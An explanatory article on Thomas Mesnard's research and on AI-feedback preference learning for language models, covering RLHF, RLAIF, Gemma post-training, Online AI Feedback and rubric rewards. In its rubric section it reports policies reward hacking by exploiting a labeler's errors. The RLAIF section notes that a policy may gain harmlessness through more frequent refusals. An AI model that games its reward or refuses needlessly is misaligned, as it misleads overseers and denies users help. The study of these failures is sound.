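# Thomas Mesnard's Work on AI Feedback and Preference Learning for Language Models

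## Who is Thomas Mesnard, and what part did he have in this work?

Thomas Mesnard is a machine learning researcher at Google DeepMind. He works on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and much of his recent work concerns a late stage of their training. After the first stage, a model is good at continuing text but not much else. To make it answer questions the way people want, developers usually show people two responses to the same request, record which one they prefer, and adjust the model to produce more responses like the preferred ones. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It requires many human judgments and relies on a simple mathematical description of preferences.

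Mesnard is a co-author of three papers that try to change parts of that procedure. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), with Harrison Lee as first author, tests a language model in place of human raters. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), with Rémi Munos as first author, replaces the simple model of preference with a richer one. A 2024 paper on Online AI Feedback uses a language model to judge responses from the model being trained as training proceeds. Mesnard is also listed first on the 2024 report that introduced Gemma, Google's family of openly released language models.

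LLMpeople, an unofficial directory of researchers, listed Thomas Mesnard as a staff research scientist in Zurich when his entry was last reviewed in April 2026. Mila, the Montreal AI institute where his published work began, lists him as an alumnus. He does not appear to have commented publicly on AI risk or policy.

### Brains first

In *Towards Biologically Plausible Deep Learning*, one of Mesnard's early papers, Bengio, Lee and colleagues (2015) looked for a more brain-like version of backpropagation, the algorithm by which almost all neural networks learn. Backpropagation passes error signals backwards through the network to work out how much each connection contributed to a mistake, and neuroscientists have long objected that this does not fit what they know about the brain. Mesnard was the fourth of five authors, all then at the University of Montreal. The first was Yoshua Bengio, one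 of the founders of deep learning.

They started from spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), in which a connection between two neurons tends to strengthen when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and to weaken when the order is reversed. *STDP as presynaptic activity times rate of change of postsynaptic activity* (2015) is named after a simple rule that produces roughly this behaviour. While the sending neuron is active, the connection strengthens if the receiving neuron's activity is rising and weakens if it is falling. Bengio and colleagues argued that this rule amounts to gradient descent, the step-by-step improvement that backpropagation serves, as long as the neurons' own dynamics push their firing rates towards values that better meet the network's goal. The argument depends heavily on that condition, because something other than the rule has to supply the push.

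Mesnard, Wulfram Gerstner and Johanni Brea studied networks whose units communicate in discrete pulses, as real neurons do, in *Towards deep learning with spiking neurons in energy based models* (2016). *Ghost Units Yield Biologically Plausible Backprop in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a later attempt at the same problem, cites three papers that Mesnard co-wrote.

### Telling skill from luck

Backpropagation is one way to work out which of the many things that happened before a good result deserve credit for it. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent acts, collects rewards, and adjusts its policy (the rule that gives each possible action a probability) to collect more. A good result may have little to do with anything the agent did, which makes it hard to assign credit to actions.

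In *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Mesnard, Weber and colleagues proposed a way to separate the two. Mesnard shares lead credit with Théophane Weber for the paper, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2021. In their running example, a girl named Alice joins a game of soccer with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is excellent and scores the winning goal. A standard learning algorithm would reinforce everything Alice did, including her mistakes, because her team won.

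The standard algorithm here is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It changes the policy in the direction

∇E[G] = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Sₜ (Gₜ − V(Xₜ)) ].

Gₜ is the return, the total reward from step t onwards, with later rewards discounted by the factor γ. Sₜ is the direction to move the policy's parameters to make the action just taken more likely. V(Xₜ), the baseline, is the return the agent could have expected in situation Xₜ before it acted. The difference in the brackets is the advantage. An action becomes more likely if things went better than expected and less likely if they went worse. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average update, and it usually makes individual updates less noisy.

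The baseline V(Xₜ) doesn't help Alice. She didn't know how good Megan was, so she expected an even chance of winning, and the better-than-expected result is credited to her own play. Mesnard and Weber's method replaces V(Xₜ) with V(Xₜ, Φₜ), where Φₜ is information from later in the episode, such as what Alice knows about Megan's skill after the game. Given that skill, a win was close to certain, so the advantage falls to nearly zero and Alice rightly learns almost nothing from the game.

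Φₜ must be statistically independent of the action, given the situation, which is why people normally keep the future out of the baseline. The probabilities of all available actions always add up to one, so the average of Sₜ over those actions is the gradient of a constant, which is zero. Multiplying Sₜ by a baseline that does not vary with the action still gives an average of zero, so subtracting the baseline introduces no bias. If Φₜ contains information about the action, the baseline will be higher after good actions and lower after bad ones, and subtracting it will remove credit the agent should have received. In the extreme case, hindsight predicts every return perfectly, every advantage is zero, and learning stops. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, since the agent treats every outcome as chance. They prove that when independence holds, the update is unbiased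 and the variance of the advantage is no higher than with the ordinary baseline.

In practice, they train one network to produce Φₜ from the whole episode and reward it for helping to predict the return. A second network predicts the action from Xₜ and Φₜ. They penalize the first network whenever Φₜ makes these predictions more accurate than the policy's own probabilities.

One of their tests, High-Variance-Key-To-Door, shows the size of the problem. The agent walks through three rooms in a small grid world. In the first, it can pick up a key for no immediate reward. In the second, it can gather ten apples, which are worth either 1 point each or 10 points each, chosen at random once per episode. In the last, it earns 1 point for opening a door if it has the key. Without the key, an agent that already gathers every apple ends with 10 or 100 points, so its baseline in the first room is 55.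 The advantages are then as follows.

| | Apples worth 10 | Apples worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline, key and door | +46 | −44 |
| Ordinary baseline, no key or door | +45 | −45 |
| Hindsight baseline, key and door | +1 | +1 |
| Hindsight baseline, no key or door | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary baseline leaves in a 90-point swing due to luck, which obscures the one point due to skill. Hindsight about how many points apples are worth, which the agent's choice in the first room cannot affect, removes that swing and leaves only the one point. In medians over ten runs, a conventional actor-critic agent (one that learns with the ordinary baseline) needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80 percent chance of opening the door, while the hindsight agents solved the task quickly and consistently. When every apple was always worth 1 point, the conventional agent did well and the new method matched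 it.

In a simpler one-step task with hardly any noise in the rewards, the method did worse than plain REINFORCE, because the learned Φₜ was not perfectly independent of the action and part of the action's effect was counted as luck. The experiments also used toy environments, and the authors left larger ones for later work. Mesnard was later first author of *Quantile Credit Assignment* (2023) and fourth of six authors on a 2024 survey of credit assignment. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) cites both, along with the 2021 conference paper.

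### The standard recipe, in the first Gemma models

REINFORCE is also the link to language models. *Gemma* (2024), the Gemma Team's report on the family's first two models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, describes a version of RLHF whose last step is a variant of REINFORCE. The team mentions no hindsight baseline, so the two projects have REINFORCE itself in common. Gemma's version of RLHF is a good one to learn from because all three of Mesnard's preference papers change some part of it.

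Training starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on example prompts with good responses, so that it learns to imitate them. For Gemma the examples were all in English, some written by people and some synthetic. The result is the supervised fine-tuned model, or SFT model, which serves as the starting point for everything after it. (From here on, "policy" means the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.)

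Next, human raters compare pairs of responses and say which they prefer. A learning algorithm cannot do much with a heap of comparisons directly; it wants a number for each response. The Gemma team got one by training a reward model under the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952 that the chance of preferring one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂, its usual form is

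P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])),

where r is the score. Equal scores give an even chance. A lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two gives 88 percent. Training adjusts r until the choices the raters really made come out as probable as possible. Only differences matter, so adding five points to every score would change nothing.

Giving each response a single score is convenient, but it can't represent some preferences. Suppose most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No three scores can reproduce that, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* drops the single score partly for this reason.

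The last step is reinforcement learning proper. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this tends to go wrong. The reward model has learned from a limited set of comparisons, and a policy that optimises hard against it can find responses that score well without being any good, a failure known as reward hacking. So the Gemma team added a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. In its standard form the policy π maximises

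E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the SFT model and β sets the price of drift. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL penalty: the average, over responses the policy writes, of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). A response that the policy now gives ten times as often as the SFT model did costs about 2.3β points of reward. The policy can still change a good deal, but each departure has to earn its keep.

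The Gemma team found that supervised fine-tuning and RLHF both mattered for the final quality. Human raters compared the release candidates with Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct, an open model of about the same size as the larger Gemma. On roughly 1,000 prompts that tested instruction following and creative and coding tasks, the 7-billion-parameter Gemma had a win rate of 51.7 percent, with ties split evenly. That is close to a draw, with a 95 percent interval of 49.6 to 53.8 percent. Its lead was clearer on about 400 safety prompts, where its win rate was 58 percent.

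### An AI judge, but only for the engineers

Human raters supplied the comparisons that trained the Gemma reward model. A language model did some judging too, in two other places.

One was the choice of examples for supervised fine-tuning. To compare two mixtures of training data, the team generated responses from a test model and a baseline model on the same prompts, shuffled each pair, and had a larger, more capable model choose the better response. Separate sets of prompts covered abilities such as factuality, creativity and safety. To bring the judge models' choices closer to human preferences, the team had the models reason step by step before answering, or gave them rubrics and written principles to apply.

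The other was the reinforcement learning stage, where *Gemma* describes a similar automatic rater that helped the team tune the algorithm's settings and limit reward hacking. A policy that exploits flaws in its reward model will get rising scores, but a second rater with different flaws may detect that the responses have not improved.

In both places, engineers used the AI's verdicts to decide what to run next. The reward model was not trained on those verdicts, as it would be in RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). The RLAIF and Nash papers both date from 2023, and Google released the first Gemma models in February 2024, yet the published recipe uses the conventional reward signal, human comparisons turned into Bradley-Terry scores.

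### What changed in later Gemmas

The recipe changed in *Gemma 2* (2024), which covers models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The example responses for supervised fine-tuning came mostly from a larger "teacher" model. The team also had the smaller model write its own responses and trained it to match the teacher's word-by-word probabilities on that text. This is a form of AI supervision, though it doesn't involve comparing two responses. The RLHF algorithm stayed much the same, but the reward model was now about ten times the size of the policy and focused more on multi-turn conversations. Finally, the team averaged the parameters of models from different runs.

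*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a still larger role for the teacher and a reinforcement learning stage rebuilt around three newer techniques, BOND, WARM and WARP. BOND trains a policy to imitate the best of several sampled responses, WARM averages several reward models into one, and WARP does the same for policies. The team still used reward models trained on human feedback, but added two signals that don't depend on anyone's opinion: whether a program runs correctly, and whether the answer to a maths problem is right. Developers can train a model on tasks like these without human comparisons or an AI judge, but they can't do so for tone, tact or the quality of a summary.

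The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 1338 on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous models, while the Gemma 2 model of the same size scored 1220. It is impossible to tell how much of that gain came from the new rewards, because the pre-training data and the architecture also changed. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the current generation, which keeps a post-training approach similar to Gemma 3's and adds a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

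### His share of the credit

*Gemma* lists Mesnard first among its twelve core contributors, in an order that is not alphabetical. It lists the project's leads separately (Armand Joulin, Noah Fiedel and Evan Senter, with Alek Andreev and Kathleen Kenealy as technical leads), so his position does not mean he led the project. *Gemma* does not specify what each core contributor did.

Of the first three Gemma reports, only the first lists Mesnard as first author. In *Gemma 2* he is seventh among the core contributors, behind Morgane Riviere and three others who share equal credit with her. The Gemma 3 report, which Mila includes among his publications, lists Aishwarya Kamath first. *MedGemma Technical Report* (Yang, Sellergren and colleagues, 2025) lists him as a contributor to a medical offshoot of Gemma, but *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Mahvar and colleagues, 2026) does not.

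Mesnard is listed further down on the preference papers. ML Anthology's publication list, *Mesnard, Thomas*, places him fourth of eleven authors on *RLAIF vs. RLHF* and ninth of eighteen on *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, where he is not marked as an equal contributor. He is eighth of twelve on the Online AI Feedback paper, whose contribution statement lists his part as "helped implement initial codebase, gave comments on the paper." The ideas and results in each of the three papers belong to all of its authors.

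## Can a language model replace human raters?

Human comparisons are the slow and expensive part of RLHF, and by 2022 language models had become good enough at judging text for researchers to try them as raters. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this first. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless using short written principles instead of human labels for harm. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ..."

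The training had two stages. In the first, a helpful but unguarded model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, criticised its own answers against a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote them. The team then fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. In the second stage, that model wrote pairs of responses, and another language model picked the less harmful of each pair according to one of the principles. The team trained a reward model on about 183,000 of these AI choices and about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness. The rest of the training followed the usual RLHF procedure.

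Crowdworkers preferred the assistant trained with AI labels for harm to those trained with human labels, but this doesn't establish whether AI labels are as good as human ones. The two kinds of assistant began reinforcement learning from different models. The human labels also came from a period when raters often rewarded evasive answers, while the crowdworkers in the final test were told to mark such answers down. Anthropic still used human labels for helpfulness.

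*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), the first of Mesnard's three preference papers, supplied the missing comparison between human and AI labels. The team trained policies in nearly the same way on each kind of label, then asked people which responses they preferred. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue.

### How the labeler gives a preference

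The main AI labeler was the large version of PaLM 2, a Google model family. It was trained to follow instructions but not specifically to rate text. For summaries, the prompt contained an instruction, sometimes a few worked examples, a post with two candidate summaries, and the ending "Preferred Summary=".

A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability, so the team could read off its probabilities for "1" and "2" without having it write an answer. They then rescaled the two probabilities to add up to one. If the model gives 0.45 to "1" and 0.15 to "2", the label is 0.75 to 0.25. This soft label keeps some record of how confident the model was. Bai and colleagues had already found that soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones.

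Labelers also have position bias, meaning the order of the two candidates affects their choice. Lee and colleagues asked about every pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. If the labeler gives summary A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the final label for A is 0.6. In their tests, the large PaLM 2 picked the same position both times for 18 percent of pairs, compared with 21 percent for the small version and 56 percent for the extra-small version. The large model's bias was nearly always towards the first candidate, and the smaller models' towards the second.

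In chain-of-thought prompting, the labeler first explains which response is better, and the team adds that explanation to the prompt before reading the probabilities. On summaries, a bare instruction gave 76.1 percent agreement with human raters, and a detailed instruction with reasoning gave 78.0 percent. Other plausible improvements lowered agreement, including adding eight worked examples, which brought it down to 69.8 percent, and averaging over 16 randomly varied explanations.

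### From labels to a policy

The reward model learns from soft labels much as it does from human choices. If p is the label for the first response, training minimises

−p log σ(r₁ − r₂) − (1 − p) log σ(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the Bradley-Terry curve. The loss is lowest when σ(r₁ − r₂) equals p. A label of 0.6 therefore asks for a gap of about 0.4 points between the scores, and a label of 0.95 for a gap of about 2.9. An all-or-nothing label would keep pushing the scores apart without limit.

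Lee and colleagues trained the extra-small PaLM 2 as the policy, using REINFORCE with a learned baseline and a KL penalty. They gave one reward at the end of each response. They trained the RLHF policies in almost the same way, but used the original human labels.

### Dropping the reward model

A reward model usually learns from responses that the starting policy generated. As training changes the policy, its responses become less like the ones the reward model learned from, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Lee and colleagues call this staleness. Developers can periodically collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model, but that takes time.

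Their alternative, direct RLAIF, has no reward model. The AI labeler reads each response as the policy produces it and rates it from 1 to 10. (Online AI Feedback uses fresh comparisons instead.) The team again reads probabilities, this time for the ten possible scores, and takes the average:

s = Σ i · P(i), for i from 1 to 10.

If the labeler puts probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on scores of 6, 7 and 8, then s = 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. The method then rescales s to run from −1 to 1. If the rescaling is linear, the result is 2 × (7.1 − 1)/9 − 1, or about 0.36. The average is more informative than the most likely score, which would be 7 for many responses of slightly different quality.

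In direct RLAIF, the labeler has to run throughout training, whereas in ordinary RLAIF it labels a dataset once. To save computing power, the team used the extra-small PaLM 2 as the labeler.

### What people preferred

Three raters judged each of about 2,000 evaluation items. For summaries and helpful dialogue, they ranked the responses without ties, which gave the win rates below. "Same-size RLAIF" is ordinary RLAIF with the extra-small PaLM 2 as labeler.

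| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, length-corrected | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF vs SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF vs SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF vs RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |
| Same-size RLAIF vs SFT | 68% | 59% | – | – |
| Direct RLAIF vs SFT | 74% | 65% | 66% | – |
| Direct vs same-size RLAIF | 60% | 56% | – | – |

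None of the differences in win rate between RLAIF and RLHF was statistically significant. Both beat the SFT model, partly because they wrote longer summaries, which raters tend to prefer. Their summaries averaged 164 and 161 characters respectively, compared with 132 for the SFT model. Lee and colleagues estimated how much length affected raters' choices and predicted the win rates for responses of equal length. This adjustment removed more than half of the lead over the SFT model on summaries, but hardly changed the comparison between AI and human labels.

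AI labels did better than human labels on harmless dialogue. Raters judged 88 percent of the RLAIF policy's responses harmless, compared with 76 percent for the RLHF policy and 64 percent for the SFT model.

A policy can also raise its harmless rate by refusing more often. Bai and colleagues pointed out that an assistant would be harmless but useless if it answered every question with "I don't know". Lee and colleagues did not have raters score these responses for helpfulness, so some of the gain in harmlessness may come from more frequent refusals.

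The team also describes one result as strict self-improvement. Only in direct RLAIF on helpful dialogue were the labeler and the starting policy the same checkpoint, meaning the same saved set of parameters, and the trained policy beat that starting point 66 percent of the time. In the same-size experiment, the labeler and policy were equally large but were different models, since one had general instruction training and the other had learned to summarise Reddit posts. The labeler stayed fixed while the dialogue policy improved, so the result shows a single step of improvement and is little evidence that a model could repeat it.

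Lee and colleagues suggest that direct RLAIF beat same-size RLAIF because it avoids staleness and the losses from training a reward model. Another possible reason is that its labeler scores one response at a time, which avoids the position bias that was severe in the extra-small PaLM 2.

### How good does the labeler have to be?

On summaries, the large PaLM 2 agreed with human raters 78.0 percent of the time, the small one 73.8 percent and the extra-small one 62.7 percent. Human raters agree with each other on 73 to 77 percent of comparisons in this dataset, so the large model appears to agree with a human rater about as often as another human would. The comparison slightly favors the model, because the team tested the models only on pairs where the human rater had been confident.

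The 62.7 percent figure is harder to explain. Guessing would give 50 percent, yet the policy trained on those labels beat the SFT model almost as often as the policy trained on the large model's labels. After length correction, the two win rates were identical.

Position bias may account for much of this. The extra-small model chose the same position on 56 percent of pairs when the order was swapped. Averaging over both orders pulls the labels for those pairs towards 0.5, so the reward model learns very little from them. If those labels agreed with humans only half the time, as guessing would, then by a rough estimate the labels on the other 44 percent of pairs must have agreed about 79 percent of the time to produce 62.7 percent overall.

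A rater's usefulness also depends on whether its errors cancel out. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) models a human rating as the true reward plus random noise that averages to zero, and an AI rating as the true reward plus a fixed bias, such as a preference for long or confident answers. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a similar rule of thumb, that human data is noisy with little bias and AI data is the reverse. More data reduces the effect of noise but not of bias, so a rater with a low agreement rate can be more useful than one that makes fewer errors but always in the same direction.

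Better agreement still seems to help. Lee and colleagues raised the large labeler's agreement from 76.1 to 78.0 percent by changing only its prompt, and raters preferred the resulting policy 59 percent of the time, though this test compared only two policies. Reward model accuracy was a poorer guide, since the preferred policy was trained with the less accurate reward model, which scored 74.2 percent on held-out human preferences against 77.9 percent for the other.

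The main argument for AI labels is their lower cost. The team estimated that, at 2023 prices, an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67, excluding the cost of training raters or setting up the labeler.

### Where the result may not carry over

Every policy in the study was an extra-small PaLM 2, and the tasks were short. A large labeler can easily be more capable than a policy that size, so the result is weaker evidence about training a model as capable as any available labeler.

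The team also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but neither RLHF nor RLAIF improved meaningfully on the SFT model after length correction. The finding that the two are comparable therefore comes from tasks on which RLHF worked.

RLAIF still involved human labels, since the team used them to choose the labeler's prompts. Combining human and AI labels brought no gain. A policy trained on both beat the SFT model 71 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for one trained on human labels alone, and the difference was not significant.

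Lee and colleagues warn that a policy can inherit and amplify its labeler's biases. They still regard carefully trained human experts as the gold standard for medicine, law and employment.

### Correcting biased labels

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, argue that simply pooling human and AI labels does not remove bias. Their remedy is to have humans check a small part of the data and use it to estimate the error in the rest. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Leaving out a weight that adjusts for differences between the two sets of responses, the corrected loss is

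average loss with AI labels − average of (loss with AI label − loss with human label) on the checked pairs.

The second term estimates how much the AI labels distort the loss, so subtracting it removes the distortion on average. The method needs fewer checked pairs when the labeler is closer to human judgment.

In one test on summaries, Xia and colleagues flipped 40 percent of the human labels at random to imitate a bad labeler, then restored the correct labels on a fifth of the data. Ordinary DPO on this mix of labels won 65.0 percent of comparisons with reference summaries. The corrected version won 78.8 percent, close to the 80.4 percent that DPO won when every label was correct.

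Random flips are an easy case, because real labelers make mistakes that follow a pattern. A more realistic test on dialogue used a weak labeler that agreed with a stronger model 62.4 percent of the time, almost exactly the rate at which the extra-small PaLM 2 agreed with people. The correction raised the win rate from 72.3 to 79.1 percent, compared with 83.7 percent when the stronger model supplied all the labels. But that stronger model stood in for the humans and also judged the results. The comparison also did not include a policy trained on the checked fifth alone, so it is unclear how much the weak labeler's labels contributed.

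### AI feedback now, and the move to rubrics

Lambert says RLAIF has become a default method and recommends trying AI feedback first. But some developers still send difficult examples to people and the rest to a model, and many companies treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Lambert knows of no study that establishes the right balance of human and AI feedback across a broad range of tasks.

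Developers also increasingly give the labeler a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt, instead of asking for an overall score. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) describe a version in which each criterion has a weight, negative for things a response should avoid. The labeler answers yes or no to each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns. If two desirable criteria have weights of 5 and 3 and a mistake has a weight of −2, a response that meets only the first criterion and avoids the mistake earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

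Rubrics are much like Anthropic's principles. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat a constitution as a general source of criteria from which one can derive a rubric for each prompt. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) applies the idea to Claude's published constitution, with weights that developers can adjust.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared rubrics with direct ratings on a fixed scale, the kind of reward that direct RLAIF uses. The best rubric version improved scores by up to 31 percent in relative terms on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and by up to 7 percent on a set of hard science questions. Rubrics especially helped smaller labelers. But HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so it favours policies that have learned to satisfy them.

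Mahmoud and colleagues show how far a labeler's approval can diverge from quality. They trained a policy with GPT-4o-mini as the labeler and checked the labeler's verdicts against three stronger models. On medical responses from the untrained policy, the labeler agreed with the majority of that panel on 83 percent of criteria. During training, the policy learned to exploit the labeler's remaining errors. Among criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent. The labeler's most common error was to give full credit when a response met only one part of a two-part criterion.

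A stronger labeler, which agreed with the panel on 92 percent of criteria before training, was much more reliable during training. The rejected share stayed between 15 and 21 percent, with no upward trend. As another defence, *Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes using several labelers and making their disagreement part of the training signal. Neither approach helps with a criterion that nobody wrote down. In Mahmoud and colleagues' tests, even with the stronger labeler, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers had become more complete, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

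## Does it help to judge the model's own responses while it trains?

RLHF and RLAIF both end with reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute and can be unstable. Direct alignment methods, a simpler alternative that became popular in 2023, train the policy directly on pairs of responses, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. But the pairs usually come from a dataset collected beforehand, so the policy gets no feedback on its own responses.

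Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to fix that with Online AI Feedback (OAIF) in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. At every training step, the policy writes two new responses and an AI labeler chooses between them.

### Learning from pairs without a reward model

The best-known direct alignment method is DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual RLHF objective, reward minus a KL penalty. For any reward r, that objective has an exact solution:

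π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best policy takes the SFT model's probabilities and multiplies each one by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the number that makes the results add up to one, and it is too expensive to compute because it sums over every possible response. But the equation can be turned around to give the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

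The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. If y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one, the DPO loss for the pair is

−log σ( β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) ).

The policy now also serves as the reward model. Training raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest updates on pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly.

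Two other methods use the same components. Let h be the difference between the two logarithms above, so the DPO loss is −log σ(βh).

- IPO uses (h − 1/(2β))², which aims for a fixed gap and penalises overshooting it. (Online IPO is also closely linked to the Nash methods in the next section.)
- SLiC uses max(0, 1 − βh), which stops pushing once h reaches 1/β.

### How a fixed dataset goes wrong

A fixed dataset can differ from the policy in two ways. First, another model often wrote the responses. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large, an older language model, assigned much lower probabilities to responses from PaLM 2 than to its own. Training on another model's responses mostly adjusts the probabilities of text that the policy would hardly ever write. Rafailov and colleagues reduce this mismatch by first fine-tuning the model on the preferred responses in the dataset.

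That doesn't fix the other mismatch, which comes from the same drift during training that makes reward models stale. The policy might learn to write clearer summaries but also start habitually inventing details, and no pair in the dataset would correct that. RLHF at least scores the policy's current responses.

### The OAIF loop

Guo and colleagues repeat four steps:

1. Draw a prompt from the dataset, ignoring the responses that came with it.
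2. Sample two responses from the current policy.
3. Ask the AI labeler which response is better, in both orders to offset position bias, and call the winner y⁺.
4. Update the policy on the DPO, IPO or SLiC loss for that pair.

They processed 128 prompts at a time and saw clear changes in behaviour after about 2,000 updates. That is roughly 256,000 pairs, far too many for people to judge during training.

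The policy's parameters affect the loss in two ways. They set the probabilities in the formula, and they influence which responses are generated and therefore which one the labeler chooses. The update accounts only for the probabilities and treats the responses and the label as fixed data, as if they had come from a file.

Text consists of discrete tokens, so a tiny change in the parameters either leaves a sampled response unchanged or swaps in a different word. Ordinary calculus therefore gives no gradient through the sampling or the labeler's choice. REINFORCE can estimate the missing part of the gradient, but its estimates are noisy, and direct alignment methods exist partly to avoid them. OAIF instead samples again from the updated policy at the next step.

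### What human raters preferred

The main tests used the extra-small PaLM 2 as the policy and the large PaLM 2 as the labeler, on the same three tasks as the RLAIF study. Human raters compared each online policy with one trained on a fixed set of human preferences. They also scored quality from 1 to 5.

| Task and loss | Online wins | Ties | Offline wins | Quality, online vs offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
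| Summaries, DPO | 63.74% | 28.57% | 7.69% | 3.95 vs 3.46 |
| Summaries, IPO | 64.81% | 31.48% | 3.71% | 3.84 vs 2.93 |
| Summaries, SLiC | 71.43% | 26.98% | 1.59% | 3.85 vs 3.23 |
| Helpful dialogue, DPO | 58.60% | 21.20% | 20.20% | 4.08 vs 3.44 |
| Harmless dialogue, DPO | 60.26% | 35.90% | 3.84% | 4.41 vs 3.57 |

In a four-way comparison of summaries, raters chose online DPO 58 percent of the time, offline DPO 7 percent, RLHF 6 percent and RLAIF 3 percent. The rest were ties. Online DPO produced longer summaries, but it still scored higher than the other methods among summaries of similar length.

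Offline DPO also overfitted. Its win rate against the SFT model, as judged by Google's Gemini Pro, dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising. For the DPO comparisons, the team picked the best-performing version of each policy, so this late drop doesn't explain the results in the table.

Developers can also change what a live labeler rewards by editing its prompt, whereas the same change in RLHF would require new labels and a new reward model. Guo and colleagues asked for responses that were "helpful and short" or "helpful and very short". Average length fell from about 120 tokens to 90 and 40, and human quality scores fell from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26. The SFT model scored 3.19, so the shortest version kept very little of the improvement.

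### Fresh responses or better labels?

In the main comparison, the online policies learned from their own responses, labeled by a large AI model, while the offline policies learned from older responses labeled by people. The results could therefore reflect the source of the labels as much as the timing of the feedback.

Guo and colleagues' test of smaller labelers suggests that the labels matter a great deal. These are online DPO's win rates on summaries, as judged by Gemini Pro:

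| AI labeler | vs SFT | vs offline DPO | vs RLAIF | vs RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-small PaLM 2 | 82.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| Small PaLM 2 | 86.9% | 46.7% | 52.5% | 63.9% |
| Large PaLM 2 | 95.2% | 82.1% | 82.4% | 87.5% |

Online DPO did worse than offline DPO with either of the smaller labelers, so fresh responses did not make up for poor labels on this task. Human raters saw less of a difference, scoring the policy trained with the extra-small labeler at 3.41 and offline DPO at 3.46.

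A weak labeler did better on helpful dialogue. When the extra-small PaLM 2 labeled responses from the small PaLM 2, a stronger model, the resulting policy beat offline DPO 59 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the large labeler. Guo and colleagues point out that choosing the better of two responses is easier than writing a good one, which may be why a weaker model can still help.

They also ran online DPO with the fixed reward model from their RLAIF experiment in place of the live labeler. This version beat RLAIF but won less than 30 percent of comparisons with full OAIF. Both versions of online DPO learned from fresh responses, so the test shows the value of a live labeler over a fixed reward model. It doesn't show how offline DPO would have done with labels from the large PaLM 2, and that comparison is needed to separate the two explanations.

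### Controlled comparisons

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training using the same preference data. An 11-billion-parameter preference model labeled a fixed dataset in place of human raters. The offline runs trained a policy directly on those labels with the IPO loss. The online runs used the same loss, but first trained a much smaller preference model on the labels and then used it to judge the policy's own responses.

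On all four datasets, the online policies had higher win rates than offline policies that had moved equally far from the SFT model, and their best results were also higher. The lead was larger on summaries and helpful dialogue than on the other two datasets.

The team then saved every pair from an online run and used the pairs to train a new policy offline. Training on them in their original order reproduces the online run. Training on them in random order did little better than ordinary offline training, except on conversations from Chatbot Arena. The benefit therefore came largely from training on each pair while the policy was still likely to write such responses. This may depend on the loss, since the order hardly mattered when the team trained the policy to imitate the better response in each pair.

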